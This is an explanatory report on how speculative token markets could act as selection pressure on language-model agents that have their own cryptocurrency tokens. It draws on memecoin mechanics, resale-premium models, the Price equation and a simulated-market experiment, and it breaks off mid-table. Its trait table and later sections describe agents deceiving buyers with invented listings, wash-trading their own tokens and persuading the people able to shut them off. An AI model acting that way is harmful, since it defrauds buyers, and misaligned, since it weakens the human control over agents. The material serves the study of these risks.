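# Which traits speculative attention markets reward in language model agents

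## What is a speculative attention market, and how could it select among AI agents?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as posting, paying or trading, using tools and stored memory. Some of these agents have their own cryptocurrency tokens. Such an agent might launch a token and open a social media account on its first day. It then posts jokes, predictions and price news to attract buyers, and pays for its computing with what the token brings in. If the token's total value passes a fixed level, the agent makes an altered copy of itself, which launches its own token. If the token doesn't pass that level within two weeks, the agent shuts down. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment that ran on roughly these rules. Elsewhere, a person usually decides whether to fund,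 copy or drop an agent, but that person can also take the token's price into account.

Agents whose tokens do well can receive more money and be copied more often. Over enough rounds, the traits that raise a token's price should become more common among the agents still running. Those traits might include persuasive writing, a talent for hype, a willingness to deceive buyers or rig trades, or usefulness. There is little direct evidence on agents with tokens, and much of the relevant evidence comes from tokens with no agent behind them, human influencers and laboratory simulations.

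### Agents, tokens and launch sites

An agent's behaviour depends on the underlying model and on its system prompt, the standing text instructions given to the model. A prompt might require sarcasm, two mentions of the token a day and silence on politics. Anyone who obtains the prompt can change a few lines and start another agent within minutes. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets up, funds or profits from it.

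A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Someone with no connection to an agent can launch a token for it. In January 2026, the Ethereum developer Austin Griffith started an agent that builds blockchain applications, and a stranger launched a token called CLAWD in its honour. According to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*, neither Griffith nor the agent was involved in the launch, but the stranger directed all of the token's trading fees to the agent.

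Many such tokens are memecoins, which people buy for the theme, the community and the hope of resale, and which carry no claim on earnings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* compares them to collectibles, whose value comes mainly from demand and speculation. Other AI tokens belong to projects that advertise a product. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) started with 1,837 AI-related listings on the price-tracking site CoinGecko. It excluded 216 AI memecoins worth $497 million, along with untraded and duplicate listings, and kept 1,061 tokens worth $16.26 billion. The price of a token with an advertised product can still be speculative. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an earlier analysis which concluded that most AI tokens work primarily as speculative instruments. In its own sample of 13 projects, one platform, Virtuals Protocol, held about 90% of the value,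 and most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million.

"Worth" here means market capitalisation, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. If a billion tokens exist and the last one sold for a tenth of a cent, the market capitalisation is $1 million, even if the pool of money the token trades against holds only $30,000. If all the holders sold at once, they would share that $30,000. Market capitalisation can also fall quickly. MOLT, a memecoin named after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, peaked at $93 million and had fallen to $25.7 million within four days of its launch. The Defiant could not establish whether the network had anything to do with the token.

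Launch sites have made it almost free to create a token. Mongardini and Mei (2025) explain in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* that a person without technical skills can create a memecoin on Pump.fun, where a formula called a bonding curve raises the price automatically as people buy. Once a token has attracted a set amount of buying, it "graduates" to an open exchange. Another site, Clawnch, lets agents launch tokens themselves. According to Base's technical guide, *Clawnch Plugin*, an agent needs to provide little more than a name and a ticker symbol, and the creator receives 80% of the fees on later trading. The Defiant reported that by early February 2026, Clawnch had launched over 8,600 tokens and agents had earned more than $1.3 million in fees. That averages about $150 per token, but a few tokens probably earned far more and a great many earned almost nothing.

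These fees depend on trading volume, so a token that doubles and collapses in an afternoon can pay its agent more than one that holds steady for a month. ClawKit's *token-launcher*, a tool for agents, comes with the pitch "The token isn't the product — it's the business model." The pitch isn't evidence that agents support themselves this way. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) quotes a Moltbook post whose author hoped to be the first agent to pay its own server bills. Its author may have been a person, because a security flaw on Moltbook had let humans post as agents.

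A speculative attention market is one in which an asset's price depends mainly on how many people notice it and expect others to buy. The memecoin market is an example. Memecoins are cheap to launch, and Clanker, an automated launch service, had produced 280,678 of them by June 2025, according to *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025). It produced 21,870 on 2 February 2026 alone. Almost no buyer can examine more than a small fraction of these tokens, so attention is scarce, and a token that nobody notices has a negligible price.

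### What selection requires

Evolution by selection can happen without genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and some variants leave more copies than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development in a competitive economy would meet all three. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reject Hendrycks's alarming conclusions but agree that selection can work on software as well as on living things.

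Variation is easy to find among token-bearing agents. An operator may rewrite a line of an agent's prompt, or a program may make changes at random. Spore.fun's program, for example, could change how often an agent posted and the style of its prompts. Two agents with identical prompts will also come to behave differently as their memories fill with different conversations.

Agents inherit traits through copying. A copied prompt passes on every word, and a copied memory passes on what the parent learned during its life, which animals' genes cannot do. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) adds two looser forms of inheritance. A developer can modify an existing system while reusing its design or data, and one AI system can learn behaviour by imitating another.

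Tokens can make agents reproduce unequally. An agent whose token earns fees can pay for its computing and perhaps for a second instance, while an agent whose token nobody buys runs only as long as its operator keeps paying for it. Fitness, the number of copies or descendants an agent leaves, then depends on price. For the population to change in a particular direction, though, price must depend on something the copies inherit. If tokens rise because a celebrity happened to mention them, some agents will leave more copies than others, but the population's traits will change at random.

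Competition alone does not produce selection. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that competitive pressure can exist where no adaptation is possible. A thousand agents may compete for the same buyers, but if no operator ever copies a winner or alters a loser, the competition redistributes money without changing the next thousand agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for the whole evolutionary loop: whether a system can create new instances, whether prompts, memories or tools persist in them, whether something introduces changes, and whether rewards such as engagement or market performance favour some variants. Most token-bearing agents are probably weakest on the first criterion, because many launch a token once and leave no successor.

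### How a price could reach the next agent

In rare cases, such as Spore.fun, a program has bred agents by rule. This makes the link between price and copying explicit and lets an observer trace each descendant to its parent.

Operators can also copy whatever sold well, and this is likely to be much more common. Someone who sees a sarcastic agent's token rise in price will write a sarcastic prompt for the next agent, perhaps without ever seeing the original prompt. The copy reproduces the visible style but may miss what made the token sell, such as a lucky launch hour or a wealthy backer. Token themes, at least, are imitated quickly. On 3 February 2026, the three most traded tokens on Clanker all alluded to Moltbook or to OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's agents. According to the guide from Base, launches constantly reuse popular ticker symbols and can impersonate legitimate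 projects. This is evidence that people copy token themes, but it does not show that anyone copied the agents' prompts.

Finally, developers can train a model on successful output. They would collect posts that came before a rise in price and adjust the model's parameters until it wrote more posts like them. Unlike a change to one agent's prompt, this would affect every agent that runs on the model, including agents that have no token. Hammond and colleagues compare training to the development of a single organism, and compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. Training on market success would mix the two, since buyers' choices would help determine which posts became training data. Training on token prices still looks hypothetical.

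### Breeders and ecosystems

The traits that selection favors depend on who or what does the selecting. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes.

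*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, retells the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt are examples of breeding because they use repeated variation and selection to improve prompts for goals that researchers have set. Tierra, Tom Ray's simulation from more than thirty years ago, is an example of an ecosystem. Its self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, with no goal beyond that. Parasites soon evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that selfish replication in such settings reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.

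A token market falls between these cases. People still control most of the reproduction, since an operator pays for the server and a social media company can close the account. Spore.fun's designers also chose the price threshold for success, but traders determined which traits would get an agent past it, each taking the other traders into account.

The PNAS paper says that easy copying and a crowd of users, hobbyists and competitors look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the people in such a crowd are still breeders, and that thousands of people making separate and often unconscious choices produced medieval crops and dog breeds. This comparison works well for agents that people want to use, but less well for speculation. A farmer who saved seed from the best wheat wanted wheat, whereas a trader who buys an agent's token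 may not care whether the agent exists next month, so long as somebody pays more for the token before then. A trait could therefore spread through such a market even if nobody buying or selling wanted it.

The operators do want revenue, and Boudry would class their agents with cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive because addiction was profitable. So this may be best described as breeding in which the breeder lets speculators set the standard. Boudry still disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026, *Reply to Boudry*) about whether AI evolution of any kind is an urgent threat, but one of their points applies directly to tokens. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises it, farmers kept control of their animals because they bred for traits that had no bearing on control, while breeding AI for cognitive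 ability may weaken control. Breeding for persuasiveness seems to pose the same risk, since an agent could persuade the people able to switch it off.

### The candidate traits

The table sets out the traits that a token market might favour, with an invented example of each.

| Trait | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Ability to change what people believe or do through communication, honest or not | The agent posts a clear comparison of two services and convinces readers to switch |
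| Hype | Communication that raises excitement and expected demand without adding information about value | "Everyone is waking up to this one. You are still early." |
| Audience manipulation | Changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses | The agent announces that a large exchange will list its token tomorrow, and no such deal exists |
| Trade-based manipulation | Moving a price or faking demand through one's own trades | The agent sells its token back and forth between two wallets that it controls |
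| Competence | Ability at tasks whose results have value to someone who does not intend to resell a token | The agent finds a flaw in a company's payment software, and the company pays for the report |

Real posts will often be hard to place in a single category. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), which discusses AI agents on social media, describes their humour, sarcasm and absurdity as ways of baiting others to respond, and suggests that they may use buzzwords to appear expert. A joke that draws attention to a token is hype, while a buzzword that leads a buyer to credit the agent with knowledge it lacks is closer to audience manipulation. Hype alone does not necessarily make a memecoin a regulated investment. The SEC staff took the view that promoters who do little more than hype a coin online and get it listed on trading platforms are probably not giving buyers reason to expect profits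 from the promoters' efforts, which is part of the legal test for a security. Promoters who commit fraud can still be prosecuted under other laws.

Traders can manipulate a market through trades alone. Wash trading, which means selling to oneself as in the table, makes an inactive token look actively traded. Mongardini and Mei also describe how a small, well-placed purchase can raise the price sharply when the pool behind the token is shallow. A common pricing rule keeps the product of the pool's two reserves (money and tokens) constant. Under this rule, if the money reserve is $1,000, a purchase of about $414 doubles the price, before fees, and so doubles the token's market capitalisation. In a "pump and dump", organisers combine trading with misleading statements, buying together and selling once others have followed.

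Persuasion fits awkwardly in the table because it is also a skill, and often a valuable one. Teachers need it, and so do doctors whose patients are afraid of an operation. Writing a post that makes ten thousand strangers buy a token within the hour also takes skill, perhaps a great deal, so a market that favoured agents who could do this would still be selecting for ability. The question is which skills the market rewards and who benefits. If an agent fixes a flaw in a company's software, the company benefits whatever happens to the token's price. Someone who bought the token for the excitement gains only if another buyer arrives.

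## What does a token's price measure when buyers plan to resell?

A buyer who plans to resell a token has to predict what later buyers will pay. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), compared this kind of investing to a newspaper competition. Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the entrant whose choice is closest to the average preferences of the whole group. An entrant who picks her own favourites will tend to lose to one who predicts what others will pick. The others are reasoning in the same way, so a good entrant has to guess what people expect other people to choose. Keynes believed that some investors reasoned several steps further.

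Keynes used the word "enterprise" for forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life, and "speculation" for forecasting the psychology of the market. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. He accepted that some patient investors ignore the crowd and seek long-run profits, but said their forecasts are harder to make and they need more money in reserve to sit out the swings. He was writing about assets such as railways and mines, which can produce income for an owner who keeps them. A patient investor in a memecoin has no such income to forecast.

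### The right to resell

Harrison and Kreps (1978) turned Keynes's observation into a model in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*. They call investors speculative if the right to resell makes them willing to pay more for an asset than they would if they had to hold it forever. In their model, the price can exceed what any investor thinks the asset is worth.

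Suppose a token will eventually pay either $100 or nothing. Before it pays out, news about it will arrive, and everyone agrees that the news is equally likely to be good or bad. Two groups of buyers will see the same news, but group A will react to it more strongly than group B.

| | Worth to group A | Worth to group B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good news | $80 | $60 | $80 |
| After bad news | $20 | $40 | $40 |
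| Today, with no right to resell | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Today, with the right to resell | $60 | $60 | $60 |

After good news, members of group A will bid the price up to $80. After bad news, group B will pay $40. Today's owner can therefore expect the token to be worth either $80 or $40, which averages $60. A member of group B who buys at $60 plans to sell to group A if the news is good and keep the token if it is bad. A member of group A who buys at $60 plans to keep the token if the news is good and sell to group B if it is bad. Both plans are sensible, although both groups agree that the token will pay $50 on average.

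If the groups are right about the $50 average, the people who hold the token at the end lose the extra $10, because they will have paid $60 for it on average. Whoever first sold the token at $60 keeps that $10, and for an agent's token this could be the operator.

Now suppose that the groups disagree more. Group A would value the token at $90 after good news and $10 after bad, while group B would stay at $50 either way. Each group still values the token at $50 today, but the price is now $70, the average of $90 and $50. In examples like this one, the premium over $50 is half the difference between the two groups' valuations after either kind of news. If both groups reacted to the news as group A does, nobody would expect to find a more optimistic buyer, and the price would go back to $50.

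An operator could also have raised the price from $60 to $70 by improving the token. If the improvement added $10 to each group's valuation after either kind of news, the token would sell for $90 after good news and $50 after bad, and so for $70 today. A rule that copies agents according to price would treat improving the token and provoking disagreement alike. Provoking disagreement may also take much less effort. For example, an agent could hint at a coming announcement in an ambiguous post, which some followers would take as proof of a major deal and others as a joke.

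The model assumes buyers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff, and that each group has enough money to buy the whole supply. It also assumes everyone foresees what the price would be after each piece of news, which Harrison and Kreps call a "heroic" assumption. Real buyers have limited money and dislike some risks. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong (2003) found in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* that for such buyers, the value of resale depends on how many units are free to trade, so the same disagreement needn't add the same premium to every token.

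The model's most important assumption is that traders can't sell short, which means borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. After good news, members of group B would think a token was worth $60 but see it selling for $80. If they could sell it short, they would push the price down. Harrison and Kreps thought that some speculation would survive short selling but would be harder to see. The assumption seems reasonable for a newly launched token, but less so for the few that become popular enough for large exchanges to offer futures, contracts that let traders bet on a fall.

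*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002) proposes overconfidence as the reason people who see the same news keep disagreeing, which Harrison and Kreps didn't explain. In its model, two groups see all the same information, but each trusts a different part of it too much. As news arrives, the groups take turns being more optimistic, and whichever is more optimistic buys the asset from the other. Each buyer pays partly for the chance to resell to someone who will also pay for the chance to resell, so small disagreements can add up to a large premium. The premium grows with overconfidence and with the amount of information the groups interpret differently, and it shrinks when there is more information they agree on. In a calculation based loosely on internet stocks, a tax of about 1.3% on trades cut the premium by only 10%.

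Scheinkman and Xiong use the model to explain why share prices and trading volume rose when companies adopted "dotcom" names. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau had studied 147 companies that did so in 1998 and 1999, and found abnormal returns of about 53% over the five days around the announcement. In a similar sample, Lee had found that trading volume rose twelvefold on the day of the announcement, although the companies had not changed their strategies. Scheinkman and Xiong suggest that a new name drew analysts and investors to the company, which produced more information for people to disagree about. A simpler explanation is that some investors mistook the companies for internet businesses. Under either explanation, the new name raised the share price without improving the company's business.

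Laboratory markets with human traders also provide some evidence. Palfrey and Wang (2012), in *Speculative Overpricing in Asset Markets With Information Flows*, gave traders a series of imperfect public clues about an asset's value. In the version their supplement describes, a coin flip determined whether each unit would pay 100 or 20 experimental dollars, and people traded for eleven 50-second periods. Prices rose above even the most optimistic belief about the asset's value, as the resale model predicts.

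The effect of wider disagreement is less certain. Fellner and Theissen (2011), in *Short sale constraints, divergence of opinion and asset values*, found that limits on short selling raised prices in the laboratory, but greater differences of opinion did not raise them further. They were testing Edward Miller's older theory, in which pessimists stay out of the market, optimists set the price, and resale plays no role. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an agent could reliably raise its token's price just by dividing its audience.

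Which group is more optimistic also has to change over time, because a group that is always more optimistic simply buys the token and keeps it. In a lecture reported in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Speculation, Trading and Bubbles*, Scheinkman described one group of investors who follow a television commentator and another who don't. The second group will pay extra for a stock because the commentator may later excite the first group, who will then buy it from them. An agent with many followers could play the commentator's role for its own token. Traders who think its posts are nonsense could still buy the token if they expect the followers to believe those posts.

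### How purchases become a price

A bonding curve builds these expectations into a formula. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the curve Pump.fun uses for every token, whether or not it has an agent. Prices are in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. For each launch, the site creates a billion tokens and offers 793.1 million of them on the curve. The pricing formula starts with reserves of 30 SOL and 1,073 million tokens, but the 30 SOL and about 280 million of the tokens exist only as numbers in the formula.

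The usual constant-product rule applies:

SOL reserve × token reserve = 30 × 1,073 million = 32,190 million

A token's price is the SOL reserve divided by the token reserve. When someone pays in 10 SOL at launch, the SOL reserve rises to 40. The token reserve must fall to 32,190 million ÷ 40, or about 805 million, so the buyer receives 268 million tokens. These figures exclude the site's 1.25% fee on each trade.

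| Stage | SOL reserve | Token reserve (millions) | Price of a million tokens (SOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 | 1,073 | 0.028 |
| After the first 10 SOL | 40 | 805 | 0.050 |
| Before the last 10 SOL | 105 | 307 | 0.343 |
| Graduation | 115 | 280 | 0.411 |

The last 10 SOL before graduation buys only 27 million tokens, a tenth of what the first 10 SOL bought. Because each purchase adds SOL and removes tokens, the price rises with the square of the SOL reserve and is almost 15 times higher at graduation than at launch. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* that the curve "mechanically" penalises late entry. Late buyers pay more even if the only thing anyone has learned about the token is that other people bought it.

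Later buyers also need better odds of graduation. Marino and colleagues consider a trader who buys on the curve, sells at graduation, and loses everything if the token never graduates. When the SOL reserve is *x*, this trader breaks even on average if the chance of graduation is (*x*/115)², which is about 7% at launch, 27% at a reserve of 60 SOL and 76% at 100 SOL. Fewer than 1% of the tokens launched on Pump.fun in September 2025 graduated. The chance rose as a token attracted money, but it was still too low for this strategy to be profitable.

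At graduation, the token's market capitalisation is 411 SOL, although buyers have put in only 85 SOL, most of it at much lower prices. Even at launch, before anyone has paid anything, the market capitalisation is 28 SOL.

The 85 SOL then moves to an open exchange, together with the 206.9 million tokens that the site had held back. Suppose the first buyer, who paid 10 SOL for 268 million tokens, sells them all immediately. This buyer receives about 48 SOL under the same constant-product rule. If everyone else then sells and no new buyers arrive, they receive a total of about 19 SOL for tokens they bought for 75 SOL. Together, the holders receive about 67 SOL, or about a sixth of the market capitalisation before the sales.

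A purchase of about 35 SOL right after a token graduates would double its market capitalisation. An agent that must reach a certain market capitalisation to reproduce, as on Spore.fun, may therefore need only one or two determined buyers, and its operator could be one of them.

### What could the price of such a token tell anyone?

Even when buyers plan to resell, a token's price might pool what thousands of people have noticed about an agent, as a share price pools what traders know about a company. One trader may know that the company's shops are full, and another that its patent is about to expire. Their trades move the share price towards a better estimate of the company's earnings than either could make alone.

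Economic theory offers a strong version of this objection. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) explain in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* that if traders are all rational and start from the same beliefs, differences in what they know cannot cause a bubble. But in Harrison and Kreps's model, traders already have the same information and disagree only about what it means, so the premium remains even though they have no information left to pool.

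A token with no earnings raises a more basic problem, because it has no payout for traders to have information about. *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?* (Dong, Wang and Wu, 2026) models such a token. Any positive price comes from resale alone, and resale only moves money from later buyers to earlier ones. Trading continues only if a sponsor, such as the founding team, maintains the market, which it will do only if it holds a large enough share of the tokens. If people learn that the sponsor's share will later fall below that minimum, the price collapses at once. Above the minimum, under some further conditions, the token can have either a low or a high stable price, depending on what buyers expect of each other.

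Traders in such a token benefit from knowing things such as how much the sponsor holds, whether a celebrity is about to mention it and how many people have yet to hear the joke. The price can combine these facts, perhaps quite well. But they all concern future demand, and some of the evidence for them is fake. Luo and colleagues describe bots that trade back and forth or post excited comments to simulate interest. Traders who judge an agent's work accurately can't be expected to win out over the rest unless the token eventually pays something that proves them right.

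Trading fees from the CLAWD token go to Griffith's agent, not to holders. Suppose a trader discovers that the agent has just written excellent software. Unless the agent shares its earnings with holders, the trader has a reason to buy only if other people are likely to hear about the software and want the token as a result. If bad software with a good announcement would impress them just as much, the trader has the same reason to buy on that news.

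## How does selection on price change the traits of a population?

When operators copy agents whose tokens sell well, the change in the next generation depends on which traits go with a high price and how faithfully the copies reproduce those traits. Biologists separate these two influences with the Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970.

### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it like this:

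change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an agent's score on a trait, *w* is its relative fitness (the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average), and Δ*z* is the average score of its copies minus its own score. The first term, the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and trait score. It is positive if agents with higher scores tend to leave more copies. The second, the transmission term, is the average of Δ*z* across agents, with each agent weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

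Suppose four agents mention their tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 times a day, for an average of 5. The first two leave no copies, the third leaves one and the fourth leaves three. If copying is perfect, the new agents mention their tokens 6, 8, 8 and 8 times a day, for an average of 7.5, so the selection term is 2.5. Now suppose the operators have a language model rewrite each copied prompt, and the rewriting makes each copy mention its token three fewer times a day than its parent did. The transmission term is then −3, and the average falls from 5 to 4.5 even though the market favoured agents that mentioned their tokens more often.

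Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated the same effect with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner imitated five singers from the previous generation. In one version, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot the surprising parts and replaced them with more obvious ones, so songs became simpler. In another version, learners picked their teachers at random and made similar mistakes, and the average song changed in almost the same way. Likewise, if agents with tokens became more excitable over a year, that alone wouldn't show that buyers rewarded excitement. The models that operators use to write prompts might tend to add exclamation marks, whatever buyers prefer.

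Nettle argues that biologists can usually ignore the transmission term because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful. People who learn a song or style, however, change it in consistent directions. Copying an agent's prompt file word for word is more like copying DNA, while writing a new prompt in the style of a successful agent is more like learning a song.

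The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population but doesn't predict anything by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals. Gardner replies that it is useful because it defines selection. He also shows that the selection term equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait. If every agent hypes its token equally, the variance is zero, so selection can't change the average level of hype, however much buyers like it.

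### Correlated traits

A trait can also spread because it tends to accompany another trait that raises the price. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate this effect from selection on the trait itself. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, goes through one of their examples, which uses 94 bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Among bugs that were otherwise alike, those with a larger thorax were more likely to have survived. Yet the survivors' thoraxes were, if anything, slightly smaller than average, because bugs with large thoraxes usually also had long wings, which reduced survival enough to cancel the advantage.

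For a single trait, as Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, explains, the change between generations is the difference that selection makes among the parents multiplied by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that offspring can inherit. For several traits at once, Lande and Arnold's rule is

Δ*z* = **G***β*

where *β* lists the direct selection on each trait, meaning the effect on relative fitness of changing that trait while holding the others constant. **G** is a matrix that contains the inherited variance of each trait and the inherited covariance of each pair. With two traits, such as hype and competence, the rule becomes:

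change in hype = (variance of hype × selection on hype) + (covariance × selection on competence)

change in competence = (variance of competence × selection on competence) + (covariance × selection on hype)

In an invented example, hype and competence each have a variance of 1, so their covariance equals their correlation. Direct selection is 0.5 on hype and 0.1 on competence. An agent one standard deviation above average in hype, and average in competence, then leaves 50% more copies than an average agent. An agent one standard deviation above average in competence, and average in hype, leaves only 10% more.

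| Correlation between hype and competence | Change in hype | Change in competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| −0.4 | +0.46 | −0.10 |
| +0.4 | +0.54 | +0.30 |

When the correlation between hype and competence is −0.4, competence falls even though the market rewards it. The direct reward for competence adds 0.1, but the rise in hype takes away 0.2. At +0.4, competence rises three times as fast as it would from the direct reward alone, mostly because buyers like hype. The two effects cancel at a correlation of −0.2, so when the direct reward is this small, a weak negative correlation can make competence fall.

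Indirect effects can be large in nature. Holsinger describes Arnold's later study of garter snakes in California, where inland snakes have about 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. Arnold's method attributes 49% of that difference to selection on the number of body vertebrae, assuming that selection caused the whole difference and that **G** stayed constant throughout.

The second assumption is doubtful for agents. An operator can add "check your work before posting" to an excitable agent's prompt, and if enough operators do this, the correlation between hype and carelessness will weaken. Even if the correlation lasts, it may only delay improvement. Svensson notes that a population with correlated traits tends to approach the best combination along a curved path and may still reach it. But some correlations would be hard to remove by editing prompts. For example, an agent with a fixed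 amount of compute has less left for useful work if it uses more on posting.

### The sign of the correlation

No one seems to have published an estimate of the correlation between hype and competence among agents with tokens. Laboratory studies have measured related traits in language models without tokens, and the sign of the correlation seems to depend on why the models differ.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 British adults and checked the accuracy of about 467,000 of the models' claims. A prompt to argue with facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when a 2025 version of GPT-4o received the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers also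 trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

By contrast, among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Selection for persuasion could therefore raise accuracy if some operators pay for a larger model and others don't, but lower it if agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. The pattern was less clear for models that companies had trained in their own ways. GPT-4.5 was among the largest in the study, but in one experiment more than 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

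Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. They found some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims in a conversation. In Lande and Arnold's terms, inaccuracy may have increased without direct selection for it.

An agent might also win buyers by being friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions and on conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Training two of the models to sound colder did no comparable harm. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard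 tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on the knowledge test. An operator who relied on such tests could therefore miss the higher error rates.

Most differences between agents with tokens probably lie in their prompts. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it, errors still tended to rise, but less and not as consistently. Warmth also differs from hype, and accuracy in conversation is only one part of competence, so an agent could be unreliable about politics and still write good software.

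### Luck and weak inheritance

Token prices also depend on luck, which no copy inherits. Prices tend to move by multiples, so the logarithm of the price is easiest to work with. Suppose an agent's log price is the sum of a trait with variance 1 and luck with variance 9, both following a bell curve. The total variance is 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.16, and an agent two standard deviations above average has a log price 6.32 above the mean. The trait accounts for a tenth of the variance, so the agent's expected trait value is a tenth of that, or about 0.63 above average.

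With natural logarithms, this agent's token would sell for about 560 times the typical price, and the agent's trait would account for a factor of less than two. About a quarter of agents this successful would be below average in the trait. An operator who copied one of them might well end up with a worse agent than the one they already had.

If many operators each copied a different winner, the luck would largely average out, and exact copies would be about 0.63 above the old average, a large change for one generation. Copies that inherited only half of their parents' advantage would still be about 0.32 above it. Snyder, Ellner and Hooker (2021), in *Time and Chance*, report a similar pattern in animals and plants. Luck usually explains more of the variation in lifetime reproduction than traits do, but genes that improve expected fitness still tend to spread.

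Luck doesn't average out well when a few individuals produce most of the offspring. Snyder and colleagues cite a population of Florida scrub jays in which the five most successful females raised more young than the bottom 250 combined, and chance was the main cause of genetic change. Agents with tokens could easily be in the same position. If a hundred operators all imitate one famous agent, the hundred copies all depend on that one agent's luck.

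An agent's long survival can also reflect luck more than skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and an amount of luck that it kept for life. In every period, the worst-performing 10% closed and new firms replaced them, half of them highly skilled on average. The proportion of highly skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. When luck was "long-tailed", so that a few firms were extraordinarily lucky, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards half. Only the luckiest firms could survive a hundred periods, and their luck was so great that skill made hardly any difference.

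When Denrell and colleagues redrew each firm's luck every period, selection favored skill even when luck had long tails. But skill declined again when luck accumulated across periods and selection was harsh enough. Tokens probably resemble the case where luck accumulates, since an agent that gains 50,000 followers from one lucky mention still has many of them a month later. An operator choosing an agent to copy might learn more from one that did fairly well in several separate launches than from one that had a single enormous success. The model leaves out inheritance, however. Its new firms were random, whereas copies of skilled survivors would have brought some of that skill back into the population.

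### Evolution in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) combines selection, inheritance and correlated traits in one experiment. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Every agent started with 1,000 units of an imaginary currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

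In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units of currency. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers in a row would bankrupt a new agent. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit of currency for each text token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent broke even if it wrote 100 text tokens per answer.

The experiment removed bankrupt agents and replaced each with a descendant of one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 created each descendant by rewriting the parent's prompt "with variation". Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money, in which descendants of random agents replaced two random agents each round. Ten runs of each version produced 1,751 prompts in all.

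| | Wrong answers fined | Length charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round to last | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Average units of text, first round to last | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
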